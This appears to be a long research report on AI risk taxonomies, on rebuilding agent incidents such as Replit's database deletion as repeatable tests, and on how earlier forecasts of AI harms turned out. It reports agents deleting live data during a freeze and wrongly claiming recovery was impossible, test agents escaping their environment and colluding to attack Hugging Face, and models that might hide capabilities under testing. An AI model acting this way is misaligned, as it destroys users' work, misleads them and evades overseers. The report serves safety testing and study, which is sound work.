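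An annotator could put the bank's problem under "lack of capability or robustness" instead of the new multi-agent category. The new category is useful mainly as a reason for testers to examine the group as well as its members. But it is still broad, covering both collusion and failures that spread from one agent to the next, which would need very different tests. Hammond and colleagues' narrower list would be a better starting point for designing either test.

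It is harder to show that the category was necessary. Slattery and colleagues built their domain taxonomy from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks that had six areas. They sorted published risks into those areas, looked for common themes among the risks that did not fit, and revised the scheme. Risks about the safety and failures of AI systems were among the most common that did not fit, and they became the seventh domain.

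Coders placed all of Hammond and colleagues' risks under the multi-agent subdomain, which suggests that they found the older subdomains a poor fit. However, they had to choose the single most relevant subdomain for each risk, and once a multi-agent one existed, it was the obvious choice for a report on that subject.

Multi-agent risks appear in only five of the 74 documents the repository covers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* presents them as distinct from the risks of single agents, but the foundation's staff wrote it with outside researchers, so it is not an independent assessment.

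People outside the MIT AI Risk Repository have been slower to address multi-agent risks. These risks were among the five least-covered subdomains when the repository used a language model to analyse a collection of AI governance documents. A tester who starts from the older copy of the taxonomy on AIID's website will find no heading for harm that arises between agents.

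## Whether incident reports can be turned into repeatable tests

A tester who has only a heading such as "multi-agent risks" has to invent the test. Supporters of incident-based testing argue that starting from a real event saves much of this work, because the tester can recreate what happened and see whether a system fails again. Recreating a reported incident under controlled conditions, called replication, requires details that published reports often leave out, such as what people asked the system to do and what it had access to.

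### What a published report contains

An early attempt produced few usable cases. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents from AIID and other sources, looking for conversations in which a chatbot or similar system had harmed the organisation that deployed it. They kept a case only if there was credible evidence for it and the exact conversation, or a large part of it, was public. That left 68 conversations.

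The yield is low partly because AIID also records incidents such as robotaxi crashes and deepfake videos, which involve no conversation to copy. Reports about chatbots can also lack the text a tester needs, since a journalist can explain that a chatbot insulted a customer without printing the whole exchange. The researchers do not report how many cases they dropped for each reason.

Le Jeune and colleagues sorted the conversations into ten categories of hazard. The most common, misinformation and fabrication, accounted for more than a third of cases. Replies that lost track of the conversation and deliberate attempts by users to derail the chatbot each made up about 10%. The categories reflect the researchers' focus on companies that deploy chatbots. For example, one covers damage to a company's brand, which a researcher studying harm to users would probably have left out.

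The researchers then wrote a corrected version of each conversation and tested ten filters meant to catch unsafe content on both sets. OpenAI's filter caught 8 of the 68 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged none of the corrected ones. Microsoft's Azure filter caught 33, with one false alarm. LLM Guard caught the most, 52, but it also flagged 35 of the corrected conversations, or 51%. The paper gives LLM Guard's false-positive rate as 40%, but that is the share of its warnings that were wrong.

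General-purpose language models did better, with GPT-4o catching 61 conversations and raising five false alarms. But the researchers had given these models the ten categories drawn from the same conversations, and GPT-4o had drafted the corrected replies. Some of the problems were also outside the ordinary filters' usual job, since a filter for hateful or violent language is unlikely to catch a chatbot that politely invents a discount. This gives some support to testing on real events, because the filters' makers had evidently prepared for a different mix of problems.

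Anyone can repeat this test of filters, but because the chatbot's replies are fixed, the results cannot show whether a newer model would make the same mistakes. To find that out, a tester has to recreate the situation and let the newer model act in it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists what reconstructing an incident may require, including all of the model's input, its exact version and settings, and the state of its tools before and after the event. The company that runs the system may have this information, but perhaps only briefly. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Incidents in the Agent Incident Ledger took a median of 70 days to become public. Unless somebody noticed the problem and saved the logs, they could be deleted before outsiders knew to ask.

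An incident is much easier to turn into a repeatable test if there is a full record of it. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe software that saves the inputs and outputs each time an agent consults its model, uses a tool or chooses its next step. A developer can later replay most of the run from the record and run only the changed code live. In one of their six examples, an agent misread a request for about $1,000 worth of shares as an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test feeds the same order to the repaired code and checks that the code blocks it.

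The tests worked as intended in all six cases, although Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together and used simulated model replies. Their method also takes the mistaken order from the record, so it tests the safeguards around a model rather than the model's judgement.

### Rebuilding an incident without the logs

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) set out to test public reports of harm by AI agents without seeing the companies' logs. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses other AI agents to find these reports and build offline versions of the events.

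Researchers had already done something similar for software flaws with a system called CVE-Genie, which reproduced 428 of 841 entries from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. Unlike the result of exploiting a software flaw, an agent incident depends on the model's behaviour. An agent may delete a file in one run and ask for permission in the next, so reproducing an incident once proves little.

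ROGUE-AI works in six steps:

1. Search agents collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.
2. A checking agent compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own investigation. It confirmed 168 records as they stood and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources and seven remained unconfirmed.
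3. The researchers kept the 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm and which they could reproduce without training a model. They sorted these into 38 classes by setting and cause, and gave priority to the best-documented cases in each class.
4. Builder agents turned 96 of the incidents into 108 replications, some incidents having more than one. They were meant to use only facts from the reports and primary sources, and to fill any gaps with neutral defaults.
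5. A model from a different company reviewed each build. Scripted programs, some reckless and some careful, checked that harm was possible but avoidable.
6. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek attempted each task, usually three times in each version.

The second step was necessary because a tester who worked from headlines alone would sometimes recreate an event that never happened. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. About 31% of the records needed correcting or conflicted with their sources, though some of the mistakes may have come from the search agents rather than the press.

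Testers also have to decide what counts as the same failure. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways of reconstructing agents' failed runs. The methods differed greatly when the printed text had to match exactly, but most of the difference disappeared when only the final database and task outcome had to match. ROGUE-AI uses ordinary code to check the end result, such as whether the records still exist, and ignores what the agent says about it.

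Every rebuild contains a hazard, the part of the environment that the report blames. The researchers pair it with a matched control, which keeps the task and whatever made the harmful action attractive but removes the hazard. For a model M, they define the effect of the hazard as:

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The first term is the chance of harm with the hazard, and the second is the chance without it. The "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard, rather than comparing companies whose systems contain it with companies whose systems don't. Companies with the hazard may be careless in other ways too, so that comparison would mix up several causes.

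If a model's harm rate is higher with the blamed hazard than without it, the hazard makes harm more likely for that model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 without it (0.2%), a difference of 17.7 percentage points.

With only three attempts per model, a model that makes a mistake a third of the time has about a 30% chance of never making it. Pooling the five models gives 15 attempts, but even if no attempt results in harm, the true harm rate could be as high as about 20%.

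### The Replit deletion as a worked example

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent then deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr, the community for software entrepreneurs that Lemkin founded. It did so during a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

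SaaStr says the biggest problem was that development work and the live site used the same database. Wang and colleagues use this shared database as the hazard in their reconstruction of the incident. A user asks an agent to fix a broken search function in a demonstration app during a freeze on changes. The project's automated tests recreate a table in the shared database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair deletes 1,206 records. In the matched control, the same tests use a temporary database.

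The five models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The estimated effect of the hazard is therefore about 0.5, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna did not delete the records in any of its 66 sessions, including later repeats. In a comparison with three sessions per model, GPT-5.6-sol never deleted them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once. Most of the deletions must have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

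The software around a model may matter as well. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside their developers' own coding products, three times each. Both models asked for permission first, and neither deleted anything.

The rebuild may not match what happened to Lemkin. heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's explanation that it ran a database command without permission because the database appeared empty. That differs from running a set of tests, as in the rebuild, although the agent's account may also be wrong. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee to run a test without deleting a database, so the rebuild is at least plausible. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot settle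 the question.

The rebuild shows that a routine check can cause serious data loss when development and live work share a database. Replit now uses separate databases for the two, which is essentially the change made in the matched control. That should protect live data however Lemkin lost his, so a tester can learn something useful from the rebuild even if the people who built it guessed the sequence of events wrongly.

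### How often the harm came back

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their replications. They count a replication as reproduced if harm occurred in at least one session. When none of the five current models caused harm, they tried older or weaker models, then changed the rebuild and tried again.

| Result | Replications | Share of 108 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one of the five current models caused harm | 57 | 53% |
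| Only an older or weaker model caused harm | 23 | 21% |
| Harm occurred only after changes to the rebuild | 16 | 15% |
| No harm | 12 | 11% |

The changes included giving the agent more turns and restoring product details that reports had left out. The researchers made the same changes to the controls and allowed none that departed from the report. But they revised only the rebuilds that had failed to produce harm, so the revisions could only raise the total. The 89% is best read as the share of replications in which the researchers could get some model to repeat the mistake.

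The harm rate per session is more informative for current models. It ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6-luna to 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Specialists probably already knew about most of the incidents, but models from four leading developers still repeated many of them.

The rate in the controls is low partly because the researchers designed them to prevent harm even by a reckless agent. In the Replit control, for instance, running the tests cannot affect the live data. The controls still show that the models rarely caused the damage in some other way.

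Individual results are less reliable than the totals. To check the builders, the researchers had a different model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm about as often with the new versions (11 of 30 sessions) as with the old ones (11 of 33). But the old and new versions matched on whether the harm recurred for only six of the 11 incidents. Some of that disagreement could be chance, given the small number of sessions, but one rebuild is not enough to decide whether a particular report is right.

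The results also show that a case's category is a poor predictor of its harm rate. Differences between individual replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates. Differences between causes, such as acting on the wrong target or having unchecked authority, explained 18%, and differences between models only 2%. A tester who built one test for each cause could easily choose a case that most models handle well and miss another that they usually fail.

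### What outsiders cannot rebuild

Of the 12 replications that never produced harm, seven involved destructive actions or cloud systems. Their reports described the harmful command but included little about the earlier conversation or the information that had led the agent to it. Three others involved agents that went outside the limits of a developer's test, and nothing in the rebuilt tasks gave a model a reason to do so. A failed replication does not show that a report is false, because the harm may have depended on the missing context.

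Even a successful replication may use a different method from the original incident. In the recreated Medicare breach, for example, agents could misuse a saved sign-in, whereas the real agent had got in without a password.

Incidents that depend on a company's private systems are the hardest to turn into repeatable tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board nobody had assigned to them, and 700 joined the attack.

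Wang and colleagues could rebuild only the first stage of the incident. They gave tasks to 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When the settings listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents used it to ask for their key. When the settings listed a read-only page, none of the 70 posted anything. The researchers could not recreate the later escape from the test environment because it relied on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure.

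Learning more about the incident required access that few outsiders get. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their findings, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from exceptions they note. Incidents like this one are among the hardest for other researchers to repeat, even though they are among the best evidence of what new capabilities can do.

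The set of tests also depends on which incidents people report and which researchers choose. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the 199 eligible incidents and OpenAI's in 50. Wang and colleagues think these counts probably reflect how many users the companies have and how open they are. Both counts include incidents from the companies' own tests. A developer that disclosed nothing would contribute fewer cases, even if its agents behaved badly.

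Of the 72 eligible incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 (86%) had no attacker, compared with 47% of the realised harms in *The Agent Incident Registry*. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which an agent's owner wanted it to do harm. Their method is also of little use for the fraud and impersonation that make up much of AIID. When a scammer clones somebody's voice, the software does what its user wants, so there is no mistaken decision for a model to repeat.

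### Old incidents as regression tests

Software developers use regression tests to check that an old fault has not returned. Tests built from past incidents can do the same for AI models, and newer models still fail some of them. Wang and colleagues ran a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 replications, and it caused harm in 12% of sessions. The original five models caused harm in 15% to 35% of sessions on the same set. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also avoided five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had made.

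That comparison leaves out 45 replications. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of them, and a setup error removed the other 15. The improvement might be larger or smaller on the full set, but the result still shows that the old tests had not become trivial.

A repeatable test also lets developers compare possible fixes. The researchers took the replications that each model failed most often, with harm rates of 85% to 98%, and added a note each time the agent received information from a tool. When the note named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. The other models improved too, though one still caused harm in 62% of sessions. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm rates were 83% to 98%.

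A written incident report could not have shown which warning would work. But people can only write warnings about hazards they already know about.

Passing a regression test may show little about cases other than the original. Chawla and Koul tested their regression tests by making 192 small changes to the repaired code in their examples, most of them likely to introduce an error. The tests caught 51, including every change that let the original unsafe action through. No test built from the same recordings could have caught 110 of the 141 missed changes, because each recording covered only one input. For instance, a test based on the mistaken share order might miss a fault that appeared only with a smaller order.

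Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in safeguards that check or limit what an agent can do with its tools. With these safeguards in place, harm occurred in about 4% of sessions across the five models, but the rate rose to 28% when the researchers altered the situation to get around them. They tried this on only some of the replications, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. Still, a developer who ran only the original cases would have been far too confident in the safeguards.

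Developers could also train their models on the published tests, deliberately or by accident, but this does not seem to have distorted the results much so far. Given the opening of each replication, three models could identify the right incident for only 12 of the 108, and those 12 were about as likely to show harm as the rest.

A pass gives no information about mistakes that only a stronger model could make. The rebuilt tasks allow at most 10 to 26 turns, depending on the simulation, so they cannot reveal a problem that emerges only after hours of work. A weak agent may also pass because it lacks the skill to cause the harm, while its successor may cause it in a way the test's builders never considered. Developers need forward-looking tests for those cases.

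Old incidents are still worth testing because the mistakes persist and the tests are cheap. Running the replications on one of the five models cost between $0.54 and $47, excluding the cost of building them. At that price, developers can rerun them before every release and still spend almost all of their testing budget looking for new problems.

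## How well categories drawn up in advance have done

To look for new problems, testers need categories drawn up before the harm occurs. Some early lists are now old enough to check. Several published between 2018 and 2023 named harms that happened later, often years later. The lists were much less accurate about when those harms would happen, how large they would be and which would become common.

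### From a capability to a threshold

A forward-looking category starts from something an AI system can do or may soon be able to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities that could contribute to extreme harm, meaning damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They include hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of the computers it runs on, earns money and uses it to run other AI systems.

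The analyst then works out a route from the capability to the harm. Suppose a criminal with little training asks a model to break into a hospital's network. The model would have to find a weakness, write code to exploit it and avoid detection. Testers can design a test for each step and arrange the tests by difficulty, from a simple exercise to a well-defended simulated network. Finally, the developer chooses a threshold, a test result that obliges it to test further, add safeguards or delay release.

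Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it failed to behave as intended. The analyst therefore doesn't have to predict who will attack or when. Separate "alignment evaluations" examine whether the model tends to use its capabilities harmfully.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong enough safeguards in place before releasing the model. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

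The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers also have to look for other risks, write scenarios of how each could cause harm, and define risk levels by what a model can do. They set points during development and use at which they run further tests, such as when they reach a certain amount of computing power.

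The two lists differ on manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked areas in the same April 2025 revision and said it would deal with the risk by other means. A developer can thus drop a forward-looking category from its thresholds because its priorities have changed, without any new evidence from incidents.

### Eight forecasts and what followed

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered deliberate attacks using technology that already existed, at least as an early demonstration, or was plausible within five years. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks and labelled each "observed" or "anticipated", so their predictions are unusually easy to check.

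The table lists four harms from Brundage and colleagues (February 2018), two that Weidinger and colleagues marked as anticipated (December 2021), and two from Shevlane and colleagues (May 2023). The recorded cases are early and well known, but there may have been earlier ones.

| Predicted harm | Forecast | Early demonstration | Early recorded case | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud using an imitated voice | Feb 2018 | Voice imitation was already on sale by 2018 | March 2019: scam on a British energy firm | Common |
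| Fake video of political leaders | Feb 2018 | 2017: synthetic video of Barack Obama | March 2022: fake surrender message from Ukraine's president | Common |
| Automated, personalised phishing | Feb 2018 | 2016: tailored tweets with links | Feb 2024: reports of state-backed hackers using ChatGPT | Confirmed, but hard to count |
| Hacking carried out mostly by AI | Feb 2018 | 2016: contest between hacking programs | Nov 2025: report of attacks on about 30 targets | Confirmed, with few recorded cases |
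| Disinformation written by language models | Dec 2021 | 2020: fake blog post topped a news site | May 2024: OpenAI reported five covert campaigns | Confirmed, with limited known effect |
| Unsafe reliance on human-like chatbots | Dec 2021 | 2019: people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot | March 2023: report of a Belgian man's suicide after weeks of chatbot conversations | Confirmed |
| AI agents breaking out of their environment | May 2023 | 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview exploited a mistake in a test's set-up | July 2026: agents in a test attacked Hugging Face | Confirmed, but without lasting independence |
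| Help for novices making biological weapons | May 2023 | Strong results on computer tasks, weak ones in a laboratory | None known | Unconfirmed |

For the seven of the eight harms that have occurred, the gap between the forecast and the recorded case ranges from 13 months to almost eight years, with a median of just over three years. A category built from incidents could not have existed before the recorded case. However, the eight harms are not a random sample. The scenarios from Brundage and colleagues alone cover 19 kinds of malicious use, and a table of the less famous ones would probably have more entries with no recorded case. For example, no well-known attack resembles their story of a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry.

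The four forecasts from 2018 were also easier to make because somebody had already demonstrated each capability. In the phishing case, researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests, and many targets clicked on the links. Brundage and colleagues needed to work out who would misuse such a tool, which is easier than naming a harm that depends on something nobody has built.

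Predictions of timing were worse. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 62% of attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The first well-known AI voice fraud came in 2019, but nobody can show that the 62% were wrong, because an outsider usually can't tell whether a person, a simple program or an AI system wrote a phishing email.

The forecast of AI-run hacking was right about the direction but took a long time to come true. The program that won the 2016 contest organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, later did poorly against human experts. Anthropic did not report a real campaign run mostly by its coding agent until November 2025. That campaign had about 30 targets, far fewer than Brundage and colleagues had imagined. In their fictional example, criminals use AI to infect hundreds of millions of devices, and tens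 of millions of people pay a ransom of €300.

Weidinger and colleagues marked all four of the malicious uses they listed as anticipated: disinformation, fraud, harmful computer code, and surveillance or censorship. Real examples of each have since appeared. In February 2025, for instance, OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to help develop and promote a surveillance tool. Most scams at the time of the paper opened with an automated message and switched to a human once the victim replied. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a language model could keep up the conversation instead. A tester could have acted on this in 2021 by checking whether a model would pose as a relative over several messages and ask for bank details.

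The evidence on disinformation is weaker. The campaigns OpenAI described in 2024 used its models but did not seem to gain much of an audience by doing so. The forecast was right that people would use language models for disinformation, but the effect on public debate remains uncertain.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests for models that pursue goals other than those their users set. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents have since acted against their users' intentions. The self-proliferation forecast is only partly confirmed. Agents have escaped a test environment and attacked an outside company, but no agent is known to have then supported itself and resisted a serious attempt to shut it down.

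They also warned that testing could itself cause harm, and that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could lead to actual self-proliferation. Events in 2026 supported the warning about testing, when models under test broke into several real organisations. Their concern about "situational awareness" matched events less closely. They worried that a model able to tell a test from real use could behave well only when tested, but in some of Anthropic's cases the trouble arose because models treated real companies as part of a simulation. The list had identified the right skill, but a tester who checked only whether models could recognise a test would have missed the danger that they might mistake real systems for simulated ones.

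None of these events caused extreme harm as Shevlane and colleagues define it. So far, their forecasts of capabilities have done well, but the forecasts of catastrophe have not come true.

A published warning does not end the lag unless testers use the category. They did use it for hacking. According to Shevlane and colleagues, OpenAI and its red team tested the cybersecurity skills of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, more than two and a half years before Anthropic's report. Having the category in time did not prevent the attack, but it let developers follow the capability as it grew and watch for misuse.

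### The unconfirmed forecast about biological weapons

The best-known forecast with no recorded case is that AI will help people with little training make biological weapons. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in early 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. Since an attack could kill a great many people, researchers have tried to test parts of the forecast without waiting for one.

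*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such experiment in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous requests were switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance.

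The tasks imitated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
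| Completion rate for the core tasks that experts had forecast | 27% | 12% |

Neither difference in completion was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. The group with AI reached more of the intermediate stages, leading at 21 of 22 steps, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

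So few people finished that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The experts had expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25 (27% ÷ 12%). The trial's main result is consistent with any ratio from 0.24 to 2.62, so it does not rule out their figure. But the experts greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI.

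The trial shows even less about later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with a fourth colleague, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out why the models had helped so little. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) concentrates on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before starting the lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. But many of them had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded.

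The success rate in the practical stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) it would have been if all 56 participants had started with a workable plan. Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure that others had blamed on a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial might find a larger benefit, but better advice would not guarantee it, since 17 of the 29 participants with a workable plan still failed.

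Computer-based tests give a very different impression. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On one test of virology laboratory problems, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

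The two studies' results are consistent if mid-2025 models contained a lot of biological knowledge but novices struggled to get good answers from them and apply those answers in the laboratory. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Neither study included the other obstacles an attacker would face, such as obtaining dangerous materials and setting up a laboratory in secret. The studies also didn't test people with professional training, who might gain more or less than novices.

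Developers acted on the biological weapons category before anyone had confirmed the risk. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop such weapons. A developer that relied only on incident records would have had no reason to do this.

### What the lists missed

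Lists made in advance also have gaps, some of which come from decisions about scope. Weidinger and colleagues covered language models but left out systems that combine language with images or other media. Synthetic media became one of the largest sources of reported incidents. Brundage and colleagues had covered fake voices and video three years before Weidinger and colleagues published their list, so a tester with both lists would have been better prepared than a tester with only the newer, more detailed list.

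None of the three lists clearly covered agents that cause damage by accident, such as a coding agent that deletes a customer's database, as Replit's reportedly did in 2025. Brundage and colleagues covered only deliberate attacks. Weidinger and colleagues wrote mainly about the text that models produce, and Shevlane and colleagues left incompetence at important tasks to existing kinds of test. Researchers had been writing about accidental side effects of AI since at least 2016, but they lacked a test that gave an ordinary agent access to something it could destroy.

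Other harms appeared in the lists but received little attention. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned cheating in exams in a single sentence, at the end of a discussion of scams and impersonation. Within two years, schools and universities around the world had students submitting work written by ChatGPT. Naming a harm helps testers little if the list doesn't indicate that it will soon affect millions of people.

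Grief over a withdrawn AI companion is a clearer miss. Weidinger and colleagues foresaw that people would treat chatbots as human, trust them too much and reveal private information. They mentioned "disappointment" when a chatbot proved unsuitable for some purpose, but did not consider users losing a chatbot that suited them very well. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed its romantic role-play, and many users described the change as losing a partner. Rowe and colleagues found that similar grief surged on Reddit when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025.

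This harm is easy to miss because the usual method starts with something a system does, and here the damage comes from the system's absence, after months in which it may have worked as intended. Testing the model's replies would not reveal it. The developer would have to ask what users had come to depend on and how they would react to losing it. Incident databases were little help either, since no single event marks the harm and the people who suffer it may not think of it as an AI incident.

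In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared predicted risks with recorded harms more broadly. They used a language model to extract 2,863 distinct risks from the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. They compared these with 967 researcher-identified risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository and 869 incidents from AIID.

Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and model limitations, which matched more than half of the incidents. Researchers gave more attention to governance, effects on society and threats to human independence, which together matched fewer than 15%. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, although these are common in the records. Rao and colleagues think this is because such harms depend on human behaviour, which is hard to predict.

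The comparison measures how often researchers discuss a risk more than how well they predicted it. Brundage and colleagues had to describe voice fraud only once to give testers a category for it, and later papers on the subject would not have improved the prediction. Some of the risks that concern researchers may also lie further in the future, or involve slow changes that never become incidents. But the finding suggests that testers who divided their time by how often experts mention each risk would give too little of it to fraud.

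### Whether a forecast can be proved wrong

Critics object that forward-looking categories are speculative and almost impossible to disprove. Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, that some might not be technically possible within five years, and that others might not happen even if they were possible. With those caveats, no outcome could have proved the scenarios wrong. A category such as "acquiring weapons" is even harder to disprove because it has no date. If nothing has happened after ten years, its supporters can reply that the models were not yet good enough or that safeguards worked.

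The critics can also point out that a list depends on who writes it. Brundage and colleagues' report grew out of a 2017 workshop of specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Unsurprisingly, one of its three main parts concerns physical attacks, with a good deal about drones. A workshop of teachers, social workers and bank fraud investigators would probably have produced a different list, perhaps one closer to the harms that became common.

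The biological forecast is especially uncertain because it depends on people's motives. Biological attacks are very rare, although the knowledge behind them has existed for decades. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people have no wish to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the skills to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give those skills to people who already have the motive. Both claims can be true, but neither is enough to estimate how many attacks to expect.

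The main reply to the critics is that testers can check part of a forecast before any harm occurs. The claim that AI will enable a biological attack depends on four things:

- a model can give correct advice;
- a person can follow that advice and succeed;
- somebody with the motive will try;
- existing defences will fail to stop them.

Computer-based tests address the first condition, and the novice trial addressed the second. In the trial, the group with AI did not do far better than the control group, which is a reason to doubt that mid-2025 models greatly helped beginners in the laboratory. A large advantage would have made the forecast look much stronger. Once someone applied the category to particular models, people and tasks, evidence could count against it.

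This reply is convincing for capabilities but much less so for the last two conditions. No test of a model can show how many people want to commit mass murder, and a developer can hardly measure how well every country's defences would work. A high score on a capability test justifies safeguards and further testing, but it is not an estimate of how likely an attack is.

A model can also pass a safety test and still be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues note that researchers can overlook abilities a model already has. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. A model that can tell when it is being tested might hide what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues also list "unknown threat models" as a limitation of testing, because a highly capable system could find a route to harm that nobody had considered.

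Testing cannot correct an omission from the list either. Researchers ran an expensive eight-week trial on biology because biological weapons were already listed. Before AI companions were withdrawn, nobody ran a trial on the grief this might cause users, and the capability tests in developers' frameworks would not have prompted one. OpenAI's framework tracks only risks that could cause thousands of deaths or comparable damage, so it would exclude this grief even after evidence of it had appeared.

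### Lists that are slow to change

Forward-looking categories can also lag, because each list reflects what its authors knew when they wrote it. Weidinger and colleagues began their taxonomy in autumn 2020, finished it in summer 2021 and published it that December. They left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, and described the taxonomy as a snapshot that they expected would need updating.

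Much later work nevertheless depends on this scheme. Slattery and colleagues made the MIT domains by extending a six-area version of it, which they chose partly because researchers cited it often and partly because its authors had revised it over several publications. Six of the seven MIT domains therefore still largely follow an outline from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and an annotator who classifies an incident in 2026 is mostly using those headings.

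A concern that appears on one list can take years to reach another. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing whether a model could be drawn into colluding with other AI systems. The MIT taxonomy added its category for harm between AI systems up to two and a half years later, sometime before December 2025. A tester who waited for the better-known MIT taxonomy to change would have lost most of the benefit of the earlier warning.

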